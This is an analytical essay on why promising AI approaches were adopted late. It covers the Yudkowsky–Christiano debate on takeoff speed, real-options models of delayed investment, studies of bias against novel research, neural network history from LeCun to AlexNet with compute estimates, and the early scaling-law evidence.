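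Yudkowsky expected the economy to fail this test for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. He thought growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, because he believed technology isn't what limits most of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but must then wait far longer for permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would add little to output. Regulations limit house-building and medicine in a similar way.

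Christiano and Cotra answered that growth could come from industries with fewer such obstacles, including semiconductors, solar panels, mining equipment, factories and data centres. Christiano expected hardware and software to make up 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. This answers the objection for the supply of computing power, and Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold expansion of chip production would matter a great deal. But it doesn't show how the whole economy would double. If a sector producing 2.5% of world output grows fourfold and nothing else changes, world output rises by only 7.5%.

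A later criticism of Christiano's test is that developers are scaling up AI much faster than AI is adding to economic output, so AI could become extremely powerful before it transforms the economy. If the first one-year doubling of output began in 2030, the four-year doubling would have to begin by 2026, with growth averaging about 19% a year from then on. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years should therefore expect the test to fail, even if each AI system until then is only slightly better than the last.

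This criticism seriously undermines the four-year doubling as a way of telling a ramp from a jump. It also weakens the idea that each generation of AI pays for the next, because investors are paying well before the returns arrive. Christiano had partly allowed for this. When Yudkowsky asked him whether the trillions of investment he predicted would come from current profits, Christiano answered "largely in hopes of future profit", although he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

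Capability can ramp up without a ramp in output if investors are willing to fund the intermediate systems before those systems earn anything. But funding that doesn't depend on income can also arrive much faster. Sudden enthusiasm among investors could raise research spending further in one year than any stream of profits would allow, which brings Christiano's condition about the $1tn year closer to being met.

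In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen objects to the whole vocabulary. He calls the four-year definition arbitrary and doubts that the worlds that meet it have enough in common to justify grouping them. He also thinks people read extra assumptions into "slow", for example that the public will have recognised the danger or that AI will be easier to make safe. A four-year doubling guarantees neither. He would rather discuss when particular milestones will happen.

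A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses milestones of this sort. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Because the milestones concern what AI could do, slow adoption by hospitals or house-builders doesn't by itself postpone them. The calculation starts with effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms.

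## The case that the delay was reasonable caution

A company can leave a promising technology alone for years and still be making the best decision available to it. Suppose a board thinks a much larger AI system has a 30% chance of paying for itself several times over and a 70% chance of losing the money. If the board declines and somebody else's system works, the board will seem in hindsight to have missed something obvious, but it had to choose before it knew the outcome. On this third view of recognition lags, the unused capacity was real, and the people who left it unused often had good reasons.

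### The value of waiting

The simplest investment rule is to go ahead whenever the expected return is greater than the cost. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the best-known account of why this rule can be wrong. *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates* lists the three features that Dixit and Pindyck think most large investments share to some degree: the company can't get all its money back if it changes its mind; the future rewards are uncertain, and information about them arrives gradually; and the company has some choice about when to invest.

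A company in this position holds something like a stock option, because it can invest later but doesn't have to. Investing now uses up the option, so a project's value has to exceed its cost by enough to make up for the lost chance to learn more before investing.

Suppose a project costs $1bn and has a 30% chance of being worth $5bn and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Investing now has an expected value of 0.3 × $5bn − $1bn = $0.5bn, so the simple rule is to invest.

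Now suppose a rival is about to try the same thing, and its result will be known in a year. The company can wait, then invest only if the rival succeeds. Coming second reduces the prize to $4bn, and the company discounts next year's money at a rate of 10%. Waiting is worth 0.3 × ($4bn − $1bn) ÷ 1.1, or about $0.82bn. The project is worth doing today, but waiting is worth more because it avoids a 70% chance of losing $1bn.

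The answer depends heavily on what is left for a latecomer.

| Latecomer's prize | Value of waiting, at a 30% chance of success | Invest now if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $1.09bn | 73% |
| $4bn | $0.82bn | 44% |
| $3bn | $0.55bn | 31% |
| $2bn | $0.27bn | 24% |
| $1bn | nothing | 20% |

At a 30% chance, waiting is the better choice only if the latecomer's prize is above about $2.8bn. The last column shows how confident a board should be before it invests. If the latecomer's prize is $4bn, a board that puts the chance at 40% should still wait, even though the project would be worth $1bn to it today.

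Some companies seem to behave like this. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines about how much capacity to build and when. The simple rule did not fit the data, while the option model explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. But mine owners have an easier problem than AI companies, because they can look back over decades of copper prices. In 2020, no AI company had a comparable record for large language models.

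Two features of AI spending affect the choice between investing now and waiting. A company that buys chips can resell them or use them for something else. If it could recover half of its $1bn after a failure, investing now would be worth $0.85bn, slightly more than waiting. But computing also gets cheaper. If the same project cost 30% less a year later, waiting would be worth $0.90bn.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

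Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. If the rival doesn't invest either, the company has learned nothing and faces the same bet a year later. The bet is then worth about $0.45bn in today's money, so the delay has cost about $45m. Even a one-in-eight chance that the rival will invest justifies waiting a year.

But every rival can do the same calculation, so they may all wait for each other. If they wait ten years, the $0.5bn bet is worth only $0.19bn in today's money. Each company would have had a sensible reason for each year's delay, and nobody would have found out whether the idea worked. That reason does get weaker with time, because a board that has seen no rival move for nine years should doubt that one will move in the tenth.

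A delay of this kind can end suddenly. Suppose ten boards have different estimates of the chance of success, all between 25% and 43%, and all expect a latecomer to get $4bn. They should all wait. If something persuades them that a latecomer would get only $2bn, they should all invest at once, although none has become more confident that the technology works. A competitor's popular product could have this effect if the other companies fear that customers who switch to it won't come back. Google, which had unreleased chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, may be an example.

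In practice, a rival's success also makes everyone more confident in the technology. An outsider who sees ten companies start spending in the same month can't easily tell whether they have changed their minds about the technology or about how much they would lose by being late, because both would look like sudden recognition.

The argument for waiting gets much weaker as the prize grows. Jones thought Google was risking the loss of a trillion-dollar technology to save $1bn. With a 30% chance of a $1tn prize, waiting a year would leave the company about $27bn worse off because the money would arrive later, even if a latecomer could still win all of it. Waiting would make sense only if the board put the chance at about 1% or less. Anyone who defends the big companies' caution in 2020 has to argue that such extreme doubt was reasonable, or that the companies could have expected to keep only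 a small part of the prize.

### How experts judge new ideas

A board will usually get an estimate like the 30% in the example from experts. If experts systematically undervalue unfamiliar ideas, the board can follow the theory perfectly and still wait too long. For example, if the true chance is 50% but its advisers report 30%, the board will wait when it should invest in the project above.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on hormone-related diseases. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 evaluators and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

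Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A professional librarian assigned each proposal's keywords from a standard medical list. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.67 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. This estimate uses only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the applicants. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

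Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more of a proposal's faults. A board seeking advice on a new method is therefore likely to get the least encouragement from the people who know most about it. But it can't simply ignore them, because their rankings also seemed more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups.

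The random assignment makes the finding about evaluators' expertise fairly secure. The finding about novelty is weaker because nobody can make a proposal more novel while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for factors including the applicants' publications and citations and the proposal's topic and length, but they couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the low scores would be sound judgement.

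Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed the citations of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 for 14 years to see what happens to novel work. (NBER's summary of the same research, *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), gives the number as 773,311.) They counted an article as novel if its list of references combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. Articles in the top 1% of their field for novelty counted as highly novel.

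Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% of articles in their field and year than comparable articles with no new combinations. They were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. A funder that judges research by two or three years of citations, as many do, will therefore tend to undervalue both groups.

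Novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals and were more likely to become highly cited in other fields than in their own. This fits with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that specialists scored grant proposals harshly, although citations and grant scores are different measures.

A 40% increase in the odds raises the chance of becoming a top-1% article only from roughly 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. Citations of highly novel articles also varied 15% more. Someone who ignored a randomly chosen novel article would nearly always have missed nothing important. These results support funding many unusual projects at low cost, but they are a poor reason to spend $1bn on one.

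Very long delays also seem to be rare. The Scientist's *The myth of delayed recognition* describes a search through 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, which found few that other researchers hardly cited for five years and then cited heavily over the next 15. This makes it less plausible that science is full of great ideas that everyone has missed for decades. It doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured an average difference between groups.

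### Stars, careers and uncaptured profits

Researchers can also avoid an idea because of who would disagree with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happens to a research area when one of its leading figures dies. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the small research areas where they had worked with similar areas whose leading figures were still alive.

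After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than they otherwise would have, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The increase was larger among the most-cited 1% of papers, where non-collaborators' output rose by about 38%. Most of the new authors came from outside the area and drew on ideas that were new to it.

The stars don't seem to have deliberately kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before their deaths, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. The increase was larger where the star was especially eminent, which supports this explanation.

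Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. A $1bn training run is more like a particle physics experiment than a typical biology laboratory's project. The findings are probably a better guide to academic AI research from the period when small groups did most of it.

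Fear for their careers can affect executives too. An executive who approves the $1bn project has a 70% chance of being responsible for a total loss. If she turns it down and nobody else succeeds, no one will know whether she was right. The company can spread its money over many projects, but she has only one career. She may therefore insist on an 80% chance of success, which is reasonable for her, even though shareholders would be better off with a threshold of 44%. She may believe in the technology more than her decision suggests.

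Companies may also hold back because others would get some of the profit. If competitors and customers would take half of the $5bn, the company would expect to lose $0.25bn by investing, while society as a whole would expect to gain $0.5bn. This problem is worst for basic research. *The field factor* notes that research combining very distant areas of knowledge may become commercially useful only in the long term, when the original investor may have little chance of collecting the return. Whether such a delay counts as a recognition lag depends on how much the company could keep. With half of the $5bn, a board certain that the technology works would expect a $1.5bn profit and invest, so doubt is still part of the obstacle. If the company's share were less than the $1bn cost, even a certain board wouldn't invest, and the delay wouldn't be a recognition lag.

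### Earlier disappointments

Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after systems failed to do what their supporters had predicted. People who remembered this had a legitimate reason to start with low expectations of any new promise.

Suppose one in ten bold claims about AI has turned out to be true. A new demonstration then appears that is four times as likely if one such claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. With a $4bn prize for latecomers, the company should still wait. A second, independent demonstration of the same strength raises the probability to 64%, and the company should then invest.

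Caution based on the record becomes an error when the sceptic ignores new evidence, for example by still saying 10% after the second demonstration. The old failures may also be less relevant than they look. If a method failed in the 1980s because computers were too slow, that failure is weak evidence of what the method can do on computers thousands of times faster. Supporters can abuse this argument, though, since almost any failure can be blamed on a lack of computing power.

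### Telling caution from error

The eventual success of a technology doesn't prove that the people who turned it down were wrong. Of ten projects like the one in the example, about three will succeed. People write histories of those three and ask why nobody saw them coming, while the other seven get little attention. A fair judgement has to start with what the doubters knew at the time, preferably from dated budgets, emails and forecasts. These are more useful than later recollections, because people tend to remember having been right.

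Whether the delay was reasonable then depends partly on how cheaply the company could have found out more. If a quick $50m trial would have shown for certain whether the $1bn project would work, running the trial first was worth $1.15bn, much more than either investing immediately or waiting for the rival. The company should have been willing to pay up to about $380m for such a trial. The risk of losing $1bn therefore doesn't justify a board's refusal to spend $50m on the trial.

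Real trials are less reliable. Suppose half of the projects that would fail at full size still pass the $50m trial. Running the trial is then worth about $0.80bn, slightly less than waiting. Small AI models are similarly imperfect trials, because scaling laws predict a larger model's error but not its abilities. Trials can also be misleadingly negative, because a method that works only above a certain size will fail a test below that size. The relevant price is therefore that of the cheapest trial that could have given the right answer, which for GPT-3 was about $5m of computing.

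Whether anyone ran the trial is often the best evidence of whether a delay was due to caution. If a good trial was cheap and nobody ran it, caution is a poor explanation, and a bias against new ideas or fear for careers becomes more likely. If several groups tried and failed, the doubters had evidence for their view, even if a later group succeeded. If a trial succeeded publicly, companies that were waiting for information then had it. In the example, entering after the rival's success is worth $3bn, and each further year of delay costs about $270m at first. A company could still have had a reason to hesitate, for instance if the rival's result was ambiguous or depended on staff the company couldn't hire.

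Quick feedback helps people change their minds. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* examined more than 23,000 books by over 6,000 authors and found that literary topics changed largely because new authors arrived, which had twice as much effect as old authors retiring. It contrasts this with Beheim's earlier research on a popular opening move in Go, which spread mainly because individual players changed how they played. The study's explanation is that a Go player with a bad strategy soon starts losing games. A researcher who is wrong about what a $1bn system could do may never find out if nobody builds one.

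Part of a delay can be reasonable caution even if the rest is not. In the invented timeline at the beginning of this report, a system became feasible in 2010, somebody demonstrated the approach in 2013 and funding arrived in 2017. If the demonstration cost $100,000 and would have worked equally well in 2010, the first three years are hard to excuse as caution. Whether the next four were reasonable depends on how convincing the demonstration was. A well-informed board could reasonably have waited for a rival's result if the demonstration justified only 30% confidence in the approach, but should have invested in 2013 if it justified 60%.

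## Neural networks from the 1990s to AlexNet

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a photograph-recognition competition by a wide margin. A year later, most of the competitors were using the same kind of network. Researchers had known the method for more than 20 years, but for most of that time nobody could have trained AlexNet on a computer that a university laboratory could afford. Nobody had published enough labelled photographs to train it on until 2009 either, so any recognition lag was much shorter than 20 years.

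### A working method goes out of fashion

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. Such a network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it needs far fewer parameters than one that treats every pixel separately. By 1998, American banks were using a system built around a convolutional network to read several million cheques a day.

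Most researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. The main rival was the support vector machine, which separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Support vector machines worked well on the small datasets of the time, and training one always finds the best boundary of its type, whereas training a neural network can end in a poor solution. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes a drift towards ever more complicated support vector machines on MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digit recognition. Yet convolutional networks held the record on that test, with an error rate of 0.40% in 2003 and 0.39% in 2006.

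Researchers had reasons to doubt deep networks. The signal that corrects a network's parameters shrinks exponentially as it passes back through many layers, and in early experiments, plain deep networks did no better than shallow ones. The deep networks may only have needed more training, but that could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer, so few people found out.

In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The group included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Two years later, Hinton's team published a way of training a deep network one layer at a time, without labelled data, and interest in deep networks started to recover.

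### From gaming cards to AlexNet

A graphics card performs thousands of simple calculations at once to draw the images in a computer game. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that can run at the same time. But until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a network on a graphics card had to rewrite the problem as a series of drawing operations. Two groups did so in 2005 and achieved only modest speedups. In 2007, the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language similar to C.

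In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained networks on one Nvidia graphics card up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. For comparison, they cited published networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they suspected that much larger ones would perform much better.

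A year later, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to train a plain network, without convolutional filters, by the standard method from the 1980s. They slightly distorted the training digits before every pass, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for nearly five days. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a new record. They asked why nobody had published such an experiment before. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reduced the errors to 31 by combining several networks.

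These results mattered mainly because they showed that an old, simple method could beat complicated new ones if it had enough computing power. A sceptic could easily have dismissed them, since the first record beat the previous one by four digits in 10,000, and reading digits is much easier than recognising a dog in a photograph.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs published in 2009, provided a harder test. It grew to more than 14 million photographs, which people recruited online sorted into over 20,000 categories. The annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Its predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had only about 20,000 images in 20 categories (*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, 2020). In the ImageNet competition, a program gets five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5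 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. They trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that had each cost $500 at launch. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the competition, reports a top-5 error of 16.4% for AlexNet and 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% given in many accounts is for a version also trained on images from outside the competition's training set.

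Krizhevsky and his colleagues said that the main limits on the size of their network were the memory on their graphics cards and how long they were willing to train it. They expected that faster cards and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

### AlexNet on older computers

AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion operations to classify one photograph. In training, correcting its parameters takes roughly twice as many more, for a total of about 4.3 billion per photograph. Training went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, so it took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two graphics cards could in theory have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five and a half days, so this estimate implies that they ran at about 31% of their maximum speed, which is plausible.

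Two comparisons by Cireşan and colleagues can be used to estimate how long AlexNet's training would have taken on an ordinary processor. They found that a graphics card trained networks more than 40 times faster than a standard 2010 processor. If each of AlexNet's cards did the work of 40 such processors, a single processor would have needed 440 days. Cireşan and colleagues also thought that processors had been at least 20 times slower at the time of the first MNIST experiments in 1998. A processor 20 times slower would have needed 24 years.

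A separate estimate for 1998 gives a similar result. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that the computers available to individual AI programs ran 500 million instructions a second. At one operation per instruction, training AlexNet on such a computer would have taken 29 years.

The table's figures for the years in between are based on a steady rate of processor improvement. The estimate for graphics cards in 2007 uses Cireşan and colleagues' figure that computing power per euro grows 100 to 1,000 times a decade, which implies that the 2007 cards were four to eight times slower than those of 2010.

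| Year | One ordinary processor | Two graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24 years or more | no practical way to use them |
| 2004 | about 5 years | very hard to program |
| 2007 | about 2½ years | 3 to 6 weeks |
| 2010 | about 14 months | 5 to 6 days |

These are rough estimates, and the ones for 2007 are probably too favourable to the older cards. AlexNet's two cards had 3 GB of memory each, while the card Raina and colleagues used in 2009 had 1 GB, so an earlier team would have needed about six such cards or a smaller network.

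Nobody gets a network like this right on the first attempt, either. If its designers needed 30 full training runs to find good settings, those runs would have taken about half a year with the graphics cards of late 2010, between two and four years with those of 2007, and more than a century and a half with an ordinary processor of 2004. Using many processors at once would have helped less than their number suggests, because computers in a cluster lose a lot of time sending each other updates.

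On this evidence, a small laboratory could not have built AlexNet before about 2007, however strongly it believed in neural networks. Somebody with a supercomputer could have done so earlier. In 1998, the largest supercomputers could perform a few trillion instructions a second. At three trillion, training AlexNet would have taken about two days, or 18 days at a tenth of full efficiency. If a $20m machine lasts four years, 18 days of its time is worth around $250,000.

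### Why AI programs had such small computers

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had noticed in the 1990s that almost none of this power went to AI. By his estimate, the power of computers in general grew 100,000 times between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran on machines that performed about one million instructions a second. As prices fell, AI laboratories had bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. A machine of about the same speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. Computers couldn't get much cheaper than that, so AI programs began to benefit from faster ones, and the power available to them doubled every year.

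Moravec thought that large computers would remain unavailable for AI. He saw no reason to use a rare $20m computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less money, and scientists needed these computers for physical simulations they could not do otherwise. He expected machines with human abilities to make economic sense only once the hardware for each one cost about $1,000. Chess and oil exploration were exceptions because chess programs already brought computer companies free publicity and oil exploration already made money.

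AlexNet was far from human abilities, but its training fits this pattern well. It was trained on $1,000 worth of gaming cards, and the large machines came afterwards. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also credits Moravec for his dates, since his curves pointed to the 2010s for insect-level prototypes and the 2020s for systems somewhat below human level. His earlier forecasts were worse. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in the 1970s, claimed that the millionfold gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems could close in ten years.

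Disbelief that more computing power would help may explain part of the shortage. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Anyone who held this view would have considered a faster computer a waste of money.

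In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged Moravec's argument that computing power limits AI. He asked whether Moravec would agree that funders could therefore have sped up the field by giving a few researchers supercomputers and dismissing the rest. He also pointed out that many AI researchers had deliberately avoided problems like vision and speech because those needed too much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought knowledge was the limit, and Hanson said Moravec had not shown that they were wrong.

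Moravec replied to Hanson that the shortage of computing power was due mainly to lack of money and only slightly to disbelief. AI had received a few million dollars over decades, too little to buy and maintain a serious supercomputer even if everyone had pooled their funds. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each of them 100 times more powerful, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political backlash would have cut funding by 90%, and that a handful of researchers couldn't have done enough trial and error anyway.

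This distinction between money and belief is too neat, because funders who had expected AI to work would have paid more for it. In 1998, the largest supercomputers were about 6,000 times as powerful as the computers used for AI programs. A government that owned such supercomputers could have used that extra capacity for AI, but a laboratory with a $10,000 workstation could not.

Even a government that believed in AI might not have built AlexNet. Moravec was among the strongest believers in computing power, but he told his critics that more specialised ways of learning seemed much better than neural networks for robots. Somebody in 1998 would have had to be right about both the hardware and the method, and would have needed a million labelled photographs when few people owned a digital camera.

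### Dividing up the delay

The wait from 1998, when LeCun's network was already reading cheques, to AlexNet in 2012 lasted 14 years. The parts arrived in this order:

- practical programming tools for graphics cards in 2007
- a large enough set of labelled photographs in 2009
- rectified units, which came into wider use in deep networks around 2010
- the model of graphics card that AlexNet used, at the end of 2010
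- dropout in 2012.

Rectified units and dropout are small changes to how a network works. A rectified unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so the correction signal doesn't fade as it did with older units. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training photographs.

The strict count leaves out years when a part was missing. If dropout was essential, the lag on this count was a few months at most, and Hinton's group spent those months using dropout. But AlexNet won by almost ten percentage points, so a version without dropout might still have won comfortably, even though it would have made more mistakes. In that case, a team could have built a winning network from the end of 2010, and the lag was a little under two years, part of which would have gone on programming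 and testing.

The looser count adds the years when a part was missing because of doubt, as with ImageNet. Pinecone, a software company, says in its account of the dataset that few people then believed more data would improve their programs. Most researchers dismissed ImageNet as too large and complex, since their programs struggled with even 12 categories. If more of them had wanted such a dataset, someone would probably have assembled it earlier, because the photographs were already on the internet and sorting them required more patience than invention. Rectified units and dropout are simple enough that they might also have been invented sooner if more people had worked on deep networks.

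If a determined team had already had the photographs and both methods, it could have trained something like AlexNet from about 2007 or 2008, so the looser lag is four or five years. For the nine years from 1998 to 2007, the main obstacle was hardware. Disbelief therefore accounts for between a few months and five years of the 14-year delay. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how soon people would have collected the data and invented the methods if they had believed in neural networks.

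Doubts about neural networks were easier to justify in 2004 than in 2011. In 2004, almost nobody could run a fair trial, and trials on small datasets suggested that neural networks had no great advantage. By 2011, Cireşan and colleagues had published two record results, although only for digits, and a fair trial needed about $1,000 of equipment, a free dataset and a few months of a skilled student's time. So few vision researchers ran one more likely because they had spent their careers on other methods than because of the money at risk, which was too little to explain it.

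This lag also ended without anyone having to persuade a sceptical board, because the trial was cheap. As a trial gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and only one of them has to believe in the idea. Hinton's group did not need permission to buy two gaming cards. A lag over a $1bn training run is different, because very few organisations can afford the trial and all of them may have the same doubts.

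### A small jump followed by a steep ramp

The table gives the winning error for each year. The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The last column shows the fall as a percentage of the previous year's error.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
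| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by 2.4 points, so a straight-line trend predicts 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower, which put it about three years ahead. But the last few points of error are harder to remove than the first few, so a straight line isn't the natural trend. Using the logarithm of the error puts AlexNet four years ahead, and using its reciprocal puts it six years ahead.

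AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results, and a trend drawn through two points could easily be wrong. None of the other teams in 2012 matched the winner of 2011. If this means the older methods had stalled, the 2.4-point gain was two years' progress instead of one. The same three calculations then give about 8, 10 and 13 years, so whether AlexNet passes the threshold depends on which calculation is used. A longer record might have settled the question, but the competition only began in 2010.

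AlexNet looks like the start of a faster trend rather than an isolated leap, because the winning error fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015 than it had in 2012. Comparison with human performance also suggests a gradual change. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AlexNet is the first entry to beat a beginner, while the better of two trained people had an error of 5.1%. No winning entry beat that figure until ResNet in 2015, so programs took about three years to go from beginner level to better than a trained human. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired this part of the competition.

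Beliefs changed much more abruptly. Only one of the six teams in the 2012 classification contest used a deep network. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. At least four of them beat AlexNet's score. Vision researchers could change their minds this fast because the test was public, the photographs were free, and anyone who kept using the old methods would lose the next year's competition.

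Companies expanded their work on neural networks over a year or so. In March 2013, Google bought the start-up founded by Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Facebook hired LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory that December, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Google was already working on neural networks before these deals, and its researchers had used a large computer cluster to train one on frames from YouTube videos.

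The purchases did not immediately lead to an enormous network, although a company willing to spend $10m on graphics cards in 2013 could have bought 10,000 times as much hardware as Krizhevsky had used. The winners of the next three competitions improved mainly through better designs and deeper networks, and engineers still had to learn how to train one network on thousands of chips.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute. That is roughly 350,000 times what AlexNet used five years earlier, so training compute grew almost thirteenfold a year on average, much faster than hardware was improving. Even at that rate, using up a 10,000-fold slack would take more than three and a half years.

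## Researchers' doubts about scaling, 2017 to 2021

By 2017, few AI researchers doubted that neural networks worked, but they disagreed about how much progress could come from making simple ones bigger. Most of the important evidence appeared between December 2017 and May 2020, so a doubt that was reasonable at the start of that period could be a mistake by the end.

### The evidence as it came out

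The first large study came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained good networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. They roughly doubled the portion each time and adjusted the network's size to suit. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time, a tenth of what Jones estimated for GPT-3. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall any faster.

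The error fell much faster on some tasks than on others. The last column of the table shows how much more data it would take to halve the error if the trend continued. The rows are only roughly comparable because each field measures error differently.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction from theory | −0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 9 times |
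| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling (words) | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu concluded that simply scaling up data and networks would probably bring predictable gains in many real applications. But language modelling was their worst case, and they said that making language models significantly more accurate would take significantly more data. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have taken this as a reason to scale up speech recognition and leave language modelling alone. Baidu had these scaling curves before anyone else but didn't build the first giant language model.

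Nearly two years later, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that the earlier studies had shown a power law between error and the amount of data, but gave no way to predict the error of a particular model. It also noted that nobody had worked out how much the error would change with model size, which anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model needed to know.

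In February 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could do a few tasks nobody had trained it for. A month later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power had always eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the successes contained plenty of human knowledge, including the design of convolutional networks, and that computing power couldn't keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Both men argued from history, and neither could say what a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would do.

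Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI came closest to an answer, in January 2020. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell as a power law with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Design again mattered little, since changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few per cent.

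Sceptics and enthusiasts could both cite these formulas. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. At the price Jones gave for GPT-3, a million times its compute would have cost $5tn. The disagreement was therefore about how much a small fall in loss would improve a model's abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left this open. They wrote that somebody should check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and that a model's abilities might change suddenly even while its loss fell smoothly.

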